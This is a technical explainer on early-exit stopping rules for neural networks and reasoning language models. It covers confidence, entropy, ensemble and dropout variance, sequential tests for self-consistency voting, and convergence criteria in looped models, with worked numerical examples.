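# Stopping a neural network early: output variance and confidence as signals, and when they can be trusted

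## What a stopping rule decides

Early exit means returning an answer before a neural network has used all the computation available for the input. While the network runs, a stopping rule compares some number with a limit to determine whether the computation ends or continues. Such rules exist for small image classifiers and for language models that write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

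*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) describes a case in which a sensible-looking rule fails. The researchers told Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model, that the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and asked for Allen's age ten years from now. The correct answer is 109. The model wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one). At seven points, the researchers copied the reasoning so far, ended the copy there, and made the model answer immediately. An answer obtained this way is called a provisional answer.

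| Reasoning tokens | Provisional answer | Same as the one before? | Correct? | Does more reasoning improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | – | no | yes |
| 128 | 99 | yes | no | yes |
| 256 | 112 | no | no | yes |
| 384 | 119 | no | no | yes |
| 512 | 109 | no | yes | no |
| 768 | 109 | yes | yes | no |
| 1,024 | 109 | yes | yes | no |

A rule that stops on two equal answers in a row stops at 128 tokens and returns 99. This is Allen's age today (162 divided by 18, times 11), and the first two answers agree because both leave out the last step. A rule that waits for three equal answers returns the correct answer, 109, but only after 1,024 tokens. Stopping there saves only 36 tokens, and the seven interruptions, at four or five tokens each, use most of them.

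The last three columns of the table show three things that are easy to confuse: whether the answer has settled, whether it is right, and whether more computation would improve it. At 128 tokens the answer has settled but is wrong, and more computation would improve it. At 512 tokens it is right but has not settled, and more computation would not improve it. While the network is running, a stopping rule can observe only whether the answer has settled. Checking whether it is right requires an answer key, and checking whether more computation would help requires both the key and the rest of the run. Every stopping rule therefore uses a measurable signal as a proxy for correctness or for the benefit of continuing.

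Stopping early can be the right choice even when the current answer is wrong. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, describe "futile" inputs, which the network gets wrong however long it computes. Stopping immediately on these inputs does not reduce accuracy, but a rule that stops only when the answer is probably correct will run the whole network on them.

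More computation can also make answers worse. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a single answer from a small language model with the most common of five sampled answers. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the vote raised accuracy from 39.0% to 40.5%. It corrected a wrong answer on 12.0% of the problems but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 10.5%. For a compressed version of the same model on harder problems, the vote corrected 4% and spoiled 7%. These rates are rough because each comes from 200 problems and a single round of sampling, but the vote spoiled some correct answers in all eight combinations of model and task.

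### From an input to probabilities

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a picture, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds them up, applies a simple function and hands the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each possible output. A function named softmax then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

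$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An image classifier might have three classes: horse, cow and dog. If a photograph of a horse in a standard pose gets scores of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives 93.6% for horse, 4.7% for cow and 1.7% for dog. A horse photographed from an odd angle might get scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

A language model does the same thing, but selects from a vocabulary of tokens instead of the three classes. It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

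### Why a fixed amount of computation wastes effort

An ordinary network performs the same number of steps for both horses. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a similar pair of pictures to show that a small model can recognise the standard horse, while the odd one needs a large model. Using one size for both either wastes computation on the first picture or gets the second one wrong. They estimate that an extra tenth of a second per image would add about 3,170 years of processor time over the trillion or so images in a large search index.

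Work on the problem has two origins, both from 2016. Graves, in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced a network that learns how many steps to take on each input. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung presented *BranchyNet* (posted online in 2017), which adds side classifiers to a network so that easy inputs can exit early.

Reasoning models have the same problem on a larger scale. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly forced models to answer partway through their reasoning and found that accuracy sometimes levelled off within the first 10–20% of the token budget. Models that set the length of their own reasoning don't always match it to the difficulty of the task. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles and found that the weaker models thought for almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones. The stronger models thought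 less overall and devoted a larger share of their thinking to the hard tasks.

### Four places to stop

A stopping rule can end computation between layers. A classifier attached partway up the network produces probabilities from the lower layers' output. If these probabilities pass the rule's test, the remaining layers don't run.

A looped model can stop between loops. It applies one block of layers repeatedly, whereas an ordinary network stacks many different blocks. Extra depth therefore adds no parameters, and the number of passes can vary. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) explains that this is attractive because easy tokens might need only two passes while hard ones get eight.

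**Between repeated samples.** Language models usually select tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency draws several answers and returns the most common one. A stopping rule can end the sampling once one answer is far enough ahead. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, cut the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7 this way, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) makes explicit that the samples estimate the model's most likely answer. That answer can be wrong, and drawing more samples does not settle whether it is.

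**Within a written chain of reasoning**, as in the age problem, the rule is applied as the text grows, often by prompting the model for provisional answers, and determines when to cut the text off. These interruptions need not disturb the reasoning. Dong and colleagues work on a copy of it, so if the rule doesn't call for stopping, the model continues from the next token.

Some commercial models now make this last kind of decision without an outside rule. According to the *Steering thinking* page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude decides for each request whether to think and for how long, with the user's effort setting as soft guidance.

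### The numbers a rule reads

A stopping signal is the number a rule uses to decide whether to stop. The simplest is confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own answer. It is 0.936 for the standard horse and 0.665 for the odd one. When an answer has several tokens, a common choice is to average their log probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long.

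Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the outputs:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, the standard horse has an entropy of 0.27 and the odd one 0.83. The maximum for three classes is 1.10, when each gets a third. Low entropy means that one output dominates. (The formula printed in *BranchyNet* lacks the minus sign. Anyone who copies it literally into a rule that stops on low values will stop on the most uncertain inputs.)

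Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but two outputs with the same confidence can have different entropies. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95. Confidence is 0.6 in both cases. The first entropy is lower because the network assigns the dog zero probability.

"Output variance" has two meanings, and stopping rules based on them behave quite differently. The first, spread across predictions, is how much several predictions for the same input differ. Suppose three runs on one picture give probabilities for horse, cow and dog of (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The average probability of a horse is 0.6, and the variance, which is the mean squared distance from that average, is 0.06. Three runs that all gave (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would have the same average but zero variance. When the predictions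 are final answers instead of probabilities, spread can be measured by counting the different answers and the votes for each. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, five samples from the uncompressed Qwen model contained 3.8 different answers on average, and the most common answer received only 42% of the votes.

Variance over time is how much an output, or a number computed from it, fluctuates over successive steps of one computation. Say the three probabilities start at (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), then move to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The variance of the horse probability over these steps is 0.015. If the next three steps give 0.61, 0.60 and 0.60 for horse, the variance over those steps falls to about 0.00002, and a rule based on variance over time would stop the computation. It would stop just as readily if the network had settled on 0.60 for cow. Wang and colleagues track the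 entropy of the model's next token, computed as if the reasoning had just ended, and stop when it no longer fluctuates much.

The threshold is the value of the signal at which computation ends. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the network stops early on the standard horse and continues on the odd one. With a threshold of 0.6, it stops early on both, which uses less computation but is riskier. For entropy and either kind of variance, the rule instead stops computation when the signal falls below the threshold. An entropy threshold of 0.5 would give the same result for these two horses as the confidence threshold of 0.9.

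A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that labels given with 0.9 confidence are right about nine times out of ten. If a calibrated classifier labels 100 pictures as horse, cow or dog, each with 70% confidence, about 70 of the labels are right. A classifier that gets only 55 right at that confidence is overconfident.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and even perfect calibration doesn't make confidence a useful stopping signal. Suppose 50% of the pictures in a collection show horses, 30% cows and 20% dogs, and a network outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for every one of them. It always answers "horse" with 50% confidence and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence never varies, so a stopping rule can't use it to distinguish one picture from another. Kubaty and colleagues give a two-class version of this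 example.

### The curve of accuracy against computation

At a single threshold, a stopping rule has one average amount of computation and one accuracy, which give one point on a graph. Measuring at other thresholds gives more points, which form a curve with computation on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Teerapittayanon and colleagues drew theirs by varying the thresholds of their side branches and measuring computation in milliseconds per picture. One rule is better than another wherever its curve is higher.

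Accuracy typically rises steeply with the first steps of computation and then levels off. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports on Ouro, a looped model trained with up to four loops. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, Ouro scored about 40% after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four. A trained stopping rule reached 66% with an average of 2.5 loops. Stopping early lost little accuracy because only a minority of questions benefit much from the fourth loop.

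The effort settings of current models are points on the same kind of curve. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average over eight reasoning benchmarks rises from 67.1% to 76.3% between two settings, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Eventually, more tokens may stop improving the answers. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the output limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another, limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens gave the same result on 99.47% of 1,319 answers, and the higher limit improved none and made one worse.

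Accuracy can fall when a model computes for longer. The larger Ouro reasoning model scored 50.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition at its trained depth of four loops and 24.3% at eight. For written reasoning, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut each of many reasoning texts at successive points and sampled 16 answers at every cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. The 9.03-point drop is probably somewhat overstated, since the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high by chance, but the 64.3% figure is harder to attribute to noise.

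How a study measures computation matters as much as how it measures performance. Studies of looped models commonly report the average number of iterations, and *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* points to a reported 50% cut in computation that was based on skipped iterations, not measured running time. A token limit is also a misleading measure of computation. In the comparison of 1,024-token and 4,096-token limits, actual use rose by only 2.9 tokens on average, because hardly any answers needed the extra room.

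How good a stopping rule looks also depends on what it is compared with. Almost any rule looks good against full computation if the last steps barely improve the result. A harder comparison is with a static budget, which gives every input the same amount of computation, set to match the rule's average. Some rules still do better. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), choosing the depth token by token beat a fixed depth at every average depth tested on GSM8K. But Dong and colleagues found that other rules saved less than the static budget on several tasks.

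## Stopping when repeated predictions agree

The average of several predictions is usually more accurate than a single one. Practitioners commonly fix the number of predictions in advance, for example at five networks or sixteen sampled answers. They can instead make predictions one at a time and stop once the spread across them is small enough.

### Several predictions for one input

An ordinary trained network gives the same output every time it processes the same input, so repeated predictions need a source of variation. One source is to train several networks, called an ensemble. In the standard method, described in the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), the networks (typically five) share the same design and training data but start from different random weights. They usually reach similar accuracy with different final weights, and they tend to disagree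 on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

Dropout is a cheaper source. During training, it switches off a random selection of a network's units at each pass, and normally it is off afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. As Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, each pass draws a 0 or a 1 at random for every unit in a dropout layer and multiplies the unit's output by it. After $T$ passes with outputs $d_1, \dots, d_T$, the mean and variance are

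$$\bar d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_t - \bar d)^2$$

The same formulas work for an ensemble. The outputs lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, and dividing by $T-1$ instead of $T$ corrects for this. For horse probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the correction gives a variance of 0.09 instead of 0.06. The random error of $\bar d$ has variance $s^2/T$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many passes. Pim and Pryer note that users often run dozens of passes per input, and each pass takes as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Dropout spread can therefore save computation only for someone who was going to make many predictions anyway.

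Dropout's spread is also less informative than an ensemble's. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) notes that the thinned networks all come from one parent network, so they may not differ much. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites earlier work in which dropout understated uncertainty and gave high confidence to inputs far from the training data. In Valdenegro-Toro's comparison on a noisy sine curve, the ensemble's uncertainty clearly shrank as the training set grew, while dropout's hardly changed.

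Language models need no extra device, because their sampled answers already differ and the votes show the spread.

### What the spread leaves out

Suppose a network has to predict a number $y = f + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true value for this input and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The prediction $\hat y$ varies from one trained network to the next. The error is the sum of three pieces:

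$$y - \hat y = \varepsilon + (f - E[\hat y]) + (E[\hat y] - \hat y)$$

Squaring this and taking the average gives

$$E[(y-\hat y)^2] = \underbrace{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f - E[\hat y])^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The cross terms vanish because the noise and the network's deviation from its mean both average zero and are independent of each other.

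Spread across predictions estimates only the last term. Suppose the true value is 10, the noise variance is 1, and three networks predict 12.9, 13.0 and 13.1. The variance of the predictions is 0.01, but the squared bias is about 9, so the expected squared error is about 10.01. Averaging in more networks of the same kind could lower it only to about 10. A rule based on spread would stop here, and more predictions would barely help, but the average prediction is still off by about 3.

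Better variance estimates can't fix this. *Position* (2025) argues that current methods for measuring a model's uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, and one of its main reasons is that they omit bias. Estimating bias requires knowing the true answers for at least some inputs.

### Uncertainty about the model and noise in the data

The noise term must be treated separately because it can make a network look uncertain when more computation won't help. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes model uncertainty, which more training data or a better model can reduce, from data uncertainty, which comes from sources such as imprecise sensors and annotators who disagree. More computation doesn't remove data uncertainty, just as measuring a table many times with the same ruler doesn't make the ruler more precise.

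A network can estimate data noise in a single pass if it has two outputs, a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. For a training example with true value $y$, the penalty is

$$\log v + \frac{(y - m)^2}{v}$$

A large $v$ shrinks the second term when the error is large, but the logarithm raises the penalty as $v$ grows, whatever the error. For a given squared error, the penalty is smallest when $v$ equals that squared error, so the network learns to output a high variance where its errors are usually large.

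With an ensemble of such networks, the total variance is the average of their output variances, which represents data noise, plus the variance of their output means, which represents disagreement between networks. Only disagreement is a reason to make another prediction. If the three networks above each output a variance of about 1, the total is about 1.01, and a rule to stop once the total falls below 0.5 will never trigger.

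The same split works for classification, with entropy in place of variance. Suppose two networks both give 50% to "horse" and 50% to "cow". Their average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. The average is the same if one network gives 100% to "horse" and the other gives 100% to "cow". Subtracting the average of the two networks' entropies from the entropy of their average prediction separates the cases. The result is 0 in the first, where the picture is ambiguous to both networks, and 0.69 in the second, where a third network's prediction would be useful.

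In practice the split is unreliable. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, 2026) cites evidence that it breaks down for ensembles of limited size. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a correlation of 0.985 between the two estimates for a pretrained network, against 0.312 for one trained from scratch. A stopping rule for the pretrained network would therefore gain almost nothing by using one estimate instead of the other.

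### A confidence interval as a stopping rule

Inoue (2019), in *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level*, turned spread into a working rule for image classifiers. Each picture could get up to 20 predictions, from ten crops and mirror images passed through two separately trained networks. After each prediction, the program averages the probabilities so far, takes the leading label and computes a confidence interval for its probability:

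$$\bar p \pm z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $s$ is their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), and $z$ comes from Student's t distribution because a few predictions give only a rough estimate of $s$. The rule compares the leading label with all other labels combined, whose probability is $1 - \bar p$. It stops when the two intervals no longer overlap, which happens exactly when the lower end of the leading label's interval exceeds one half.

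Three predictions of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.66 have a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.04. At the 95% level, $z$ for three predictions is 4.30, which gives an interval of 0.66 ± 0.10, or about 0.56 to 0.76, so the stopping rule is met. After the first two predictions, the mean was also 0.66, but $z$ for two predictions is 12.7, so the interval ran from 0.15 to beyond 1. The third prediction left the mean unchanged but narrowed the interval enough to stop.

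The rule can stop too early if two predictions are close by chance. For example, predictions of 0.550 and 0.551 give an interval of 0.544 to 0.557, which is narrow enough to trigger a stop, but two similar predictions are weak evidence about the other eighteen.

A single prediction has no spread, so Inoue added a separate condition for the first one: stop if its confidence is at least 99.99%. These are the results at the 95% level:

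| Pictures | Error with 1 prediction | Error with 20 | Error with the rule | Average predictions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 4.40% | 3.19% | 3.29% | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8.39% | 6.23% | 6.34% | 1.92 |
| ILSVRC 2012 (1,000 classes) | 31.72% | 28.04% | 28.12% | 5.36 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 30.28% | 25.04% | 25.15% | 5.93 |

The rule kept nearly all of the ensemble's benefit with between a third and a twelfth of the computation. It also beat static budgets with the same average number of predictions. However, part of this result is due to confidence alone. The rule averaged 1.57 predictions on the house numbers, so it must have stopped after the first prediction on at least 43% of them, before there was any spread to measure.

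Inoue also tried stopping whenever the average probability passed a fixed threshold. The interval rule did much better than this on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on ILSVRC. It was also easier to tune, because the choice between 90%, 95% and 99% confidence levels made little difference on either dataset, while probability thresholds of 90% or 95% were reasonable for ILSVRC but poor for CIFAR-10.

### Why repeated checks raise the error rate

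A 95% interval computed once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, misses the true value 5% of the time. Inoue's rule computes the interval after every prediction and stops at the first favourable result, so it has many chances to stop on a fluke. For normally distributed readings with known variance, an interval checked after each of ten equal batches misses the true mean at least once in about 19% of cases. With unlimited checks, it is certain to miss eventually. Inoue's rule lost only about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, but the 5% error rate does not apply to its stops.

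Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, checks after every observation whether there is enough evidence to stop. It tracks the ratio of how probable the observations are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under another. Suppose a language model gives a particular answer either 70% or 50% of the time. Each vote for that answer multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each vote against it multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, the test accepts 70% when the ratio reaches 19 and 50% when it falls to 1/19. Nine unanimous votes for the answer are enough to accept 70%, since $1.4^9 = 20.7$. With one vote against, it takes eleven in favour.

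The same arithmetic describes a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes 40% of their current fortune on the candidate at every vote. If the candidate's true share of the answers is half or less, the fortune doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, shows that the chance of such a fortune ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds no matter when the gambler stops, so *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) presents the inequality as the remedy for rules that decide when to stop by looking at the data. Statisticians call such guarantees anytime-valid.

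A confidence sequence extends the idea from a single test to an interval by testing every possible value of the unknown share and keeping the values not yet rejected. With 95% probability, the true share is inside the interval at all checks at once. This guarantee requires a wider interval. A one-sided test at a single fixed time needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors, while the sequential boundary that Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe describe starts at 2.45 and grows very slowly with the number of observations.

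### Adaptive sampling of language-model answers

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which samples answers from a language model until one has a convincing lead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) gives the stopping rule. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the vote counts of the most frequent answer and the runner-up. If every split between the two is equally plausible before sampling, then given the votes, the leader's true share follows a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$. Sampling stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half passes a threshold.

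With a threshold of 95%, four unanimous answers are enough, because the probability that the leading answer has a true majority is 93.75% after three and 96.9% after four. If one answer differs, the leader needs six votes. The rule needs far fewer samples than Wald's test, which requires nine unanimous votes, but its guarantee is weaker. Suppose the model is equally likely to give either of two answers. The first four samples still agree one time in eight, and the rule then stops with a stated probability of 96.9%, although neither answer has a true majority. The stated probabilities are right on average only if the true splits between answers are as varied as the rule assumes. *Strategic Self-Consistency* describes this as a deliberate trade, in which practical rules relax the theoretical guarantees for better empirical performance.

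Early-stopping self-consistency is simpler. It stops sampling when the answers in a small window have low entropy, meaning that nearly all of them agree. Stopping when one answer leads by a set number of votes can also work well. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) stopped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K as soon as one answer was three votes ahead, with a limit of nine samples. This matched the accuracy of a full vote over 17 samples while using 21% of the tokens. All of these rules decide how many answers to draw, but each sample still runs to its end (*MARS*, 2026).

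Recent methods bring back the sequential guarantees. The Martingale Majority Certificate, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan published in 2025, stops when it can certify that one answer has an absolute majority. Often no answer has one. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, therefore test the weaker claim that a particular answer is the single most common one. Their rule has to exclude two kinds of rival:

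- To exclude the visible runner-up, it uses a betting test like the one above. For an overall error limit of 5%, the fortune must reach 60, because the method divides the 5% among three possible failures.
- An answer that hasn't appeared yet could still be more common than the candidate. The rule computes the largest probability that an unseen answer could plausibly have, which is about 35% after 12 samples and 7% after 100, and requires the candidate's share to be reliably above it.

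In a simulation with a realistic distribution of answers, CITE certified the right answer in 93% of runs within 512 samples, stopping after about 234 on average. The majority certificate succeeded in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples. On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room cases where Qwen3-30B's answers were concentrated, CITE needed about 12 samples. In a test that deliberately made the runner-up the target, none of the methods compared certified it more than 5.2% of the time on any problem, close to the 5% limit.

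Stopping still takes many samples when the two leading answers are nearly tied. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples. The user also has to choose the candidate answer before drawing the samples that count, for instance from a separate pilot batch. Fewer samples may be needed if each one provides more than a label. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) develops a stopping rule for samples that each come with a probability for every answer.

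### When predictions are correlated

The calculations so far treat each prediction as fresh evidence. Networks trained on the same data share many of their mistakes, as do predictions from crops of one picture. Suppose $n$ readings each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, so the variance of their mean is

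$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Averaging ten independent readings removes 90% of the variance. With $\rho = 0.8$, the bracket is 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, so averaging ten readings removes only 18%, and even an unlimited number would remove only 20%. Ten such readings reduce the variance as much as 1.2 independent ones would.

Correlation also makes the spread of the readings understate their uncertainty. Because the readings move together, their sample variance is on average only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. With ten readings and $\rho = 0.8$, an interval of Inoue's type would estimate the variance of the mean as $0.02\sigma^2$ when it is really $0.82\sigma^2$. The interval would be about 6.4 times too narrow, and the rule would stop far too readily. More diverse predictions reduce this problem. When Inoue replaced the crops with 20 separately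 trained networks on CIFAR-10, the ensemble improved accuracy more, which he attributed to lower correlation between the predictions.

Whether the interval is "too narrow" depends on what the user wants to know. The shared error doesn't matter for estimating what the remaining crops and networks would predict for this picture, because their predictions share it too, but it matters a great deal for questions about the true label or a wider population. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe make this distinction for language models. They drew 30 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 for each of 150 AIME competition problems, used ten to choose a candidate, and tested on the other twenty whether it had a majority. At a 5% error level, the test certified a majority on 24% of the problems. None of these were among the 101 problems where the candidate failed to win a majority of the held-out answers, so the certificates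 look sound individually. But the candidate's average share over all the problems was below one half. The correlation between answers to the same problem, relative to the whole set, was 0.48, so for judging the model's reliability on AIME, any number of answers to one problem is worth at most about two independent answers.

Independent samples for a single fixed question are uncorrelated in this sense, and the anytime-valid guarantees apply to them in full. These guarantees concern which answer the model gives most often.

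### Agreement on a wrong answer

Inoue measured how often two networks make the same mistake. He sorted 50,000 ILSVRC pictures by the first network's confidence and compared its labels with those of a second network of the same design. Among the most confident tenth, the first network mislabelled 43 pictures, and the second gave the same wrong label to all 43. In the next tenth, the two differed on only 3 of 139 mistakes. A small experiment shows how networks can agree on a wrong label. Inoue trained a network with 10 hidden units on points in a square where one class occupied a small separate corner. However often he retrained it from new starting weights, it misclassified all the points in that corner with nearly 100% confidence. With 100 hidden units it learned the corner. The smaller network's repeated predictions agreed because its error came from bias.

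Agreement on a wrong answer is much more common when language models answer hard questions. Li and Long drew nine answers per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures include cases where the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote, which made up 6.6% of all problems for each model.

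More sampling makes the result worse on such problems. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a single sample is right in 40% of cases, a majority vote over nine samples in 27%, and a vote over 17 in 20%. The outcome of the vote becomes more stable as samples are added, even though it is less often correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small language models on most hard science problems.

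An ideal rule would therefore take few samples when the wrong answer leads, few when the right answer leads by a wide margin, and the most when the right answer leads narrowly. Li and Long derive this allocation, but it depends on knowing which answer is right. Their practical version estimates the margin from a few pilot samples and must assume that the leading answer is correct. On GSM8K, where that assumption usually holds, it made 42 errors with an average of 8.2 samples per question, compared with 44 errors for a fixed nine samples. With a target of five samples, its error rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for a fixed five, because the three pilot samples left few to allocate.

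## Stopping when the output no longer changes

Voting requires several finished answers to the same question, but a stopping rule can also use the series of results that a single computation produces, one after each layer, loop or line of reasoning. Such a rule ends the computation once these results stop changing, on the assumption that the computation has then finished. Many of these rules require almost no extra computation.

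### Change in the hidden state

The hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer or loop passes to the next. In a looped model, every loop returns a list of the same length, so a program can subtract one state from the next. If $x^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ loops, the step-size rule stops when the length of the update falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Delta^{(k)} = x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}, \qquad \|\Delta^{(k)}\| = \sqrt{\sum_j \big(\Delta^{(k)}_j\big)^2} < \tau$$

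Updates are usually larger for a state with entries in the hundreds than for one with entries near 1, so many versions divide the update's length by the state's length. In *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention*, Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis (2026) apply this relative version to the attention step within a single layer, which combines information from different tokens. They repeat the step until the relative change is below 0.0001, up to a limit of 100 repetitions. On language tasks, the median input took 5 repetitions, and 99% of inputs took at most 14.

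A short step means that the state is close to its resting point only if the steps shrink quickly. If each loop multiplies the distance to the resting point by at most $L$, where $L$ is below 1, the remaining distance is at most $L/(1-L)$ times the last step. This limit is one step's length for $L = 0.5$, but nine for $L = 0.9$. For example, a number $z$ that starts at 0 and repeatedly becomes $0.9z + 1$ approaches 10. Its first step shorter than 0.1 is the 23rd, which takes $z$ to 9.11, still 0.89 away from 10.

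If $L$ is 1 or more, the bound fails and the state may never settle. Mathur and colleagues limit the size of certain weights to prevent this. When they removed the limit from one variant of their network, its average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, fell from 88.4 to 37.8, and the loop always ran to its 100-step cap.

Whether a small change is a reliable signal to stop also depends on how the model was trained to loop. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a model that always ran two loops in training. Between the second and sixth loops, one measure of change in its hidden state fell from 0.020 to 0.003, so the model appeared to converge, but its prediction error grew. The paper calls step-size rules unsafe for such models. When the number of loops varies at random during training, a hidden state that has stopped changing much becomes a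 usable sign that the output is stable.

### Change in the prediction

A rule can also compare the probabilities that the network would output after each loop. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities $p$ and the previous ones $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the probabilities for horse, cow and dog change from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the divergence is 0.024. If they then change to (0.61, 0.25, 0.14), it is 0.0004. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) reports that Geiping and colleagues, who built the looped language model Huginn, stop the computation for a token when the divergence falls below 0.0005. With that threshold, the computation in this example would stop only after the second change.

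In some models, the hidden state and the prediction stop changing together. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examined a model that ran eight loops on average in training. The mean divergence between successive outputs fell from 0.39 at the second loop to 0.00054 at the eighth and 0.0000085 at the sixteenth, and the change in the state shrank too. Extra loops after that did no harm because the state had stopped changing. The median token had converged by loop six, but about 10% of tokens still had a divergence above 0.001 at loop eight. A rule that tested only the average would stop these tokens too early, so the test has to run on each token separately.

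The divergence measures change in the output, which is what the user cares about. But it takes a lot of computation, because the model must convert the hidden state into probabilities for its entire vocabulary after every loop.

### When the updates stop changing

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, propose a rule that avoids this conversion. They trained a small GPT-2-style language model with loops at three places among its 12 layers. Within each loop, the updates shrank rapidly, usually in five to ten steps, but kept changing direction, so the state moved in a spiral. The cosine of the angle between successive updates settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees.

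Their second-order rule measures how much one update differs from the one before, which they call acceleration:

$$a^{(k)} = \|\Delta^{(k)} - \Delta^{(k-1)}\|$$

The loop ends when $a^{(k)}$ is below the threshold twice in a row. The second check guards against a single chance dip.

Pappone and colleagues compared the three rules at thresholds from 0.00001 to 0.01. With the second-order rule, raising the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of prediction quality. The divergence rule also preserved prediction quality but was slower. The step-size rule was fast, but prediction quality declined above 0.001 and dropped sharply at 0.01.

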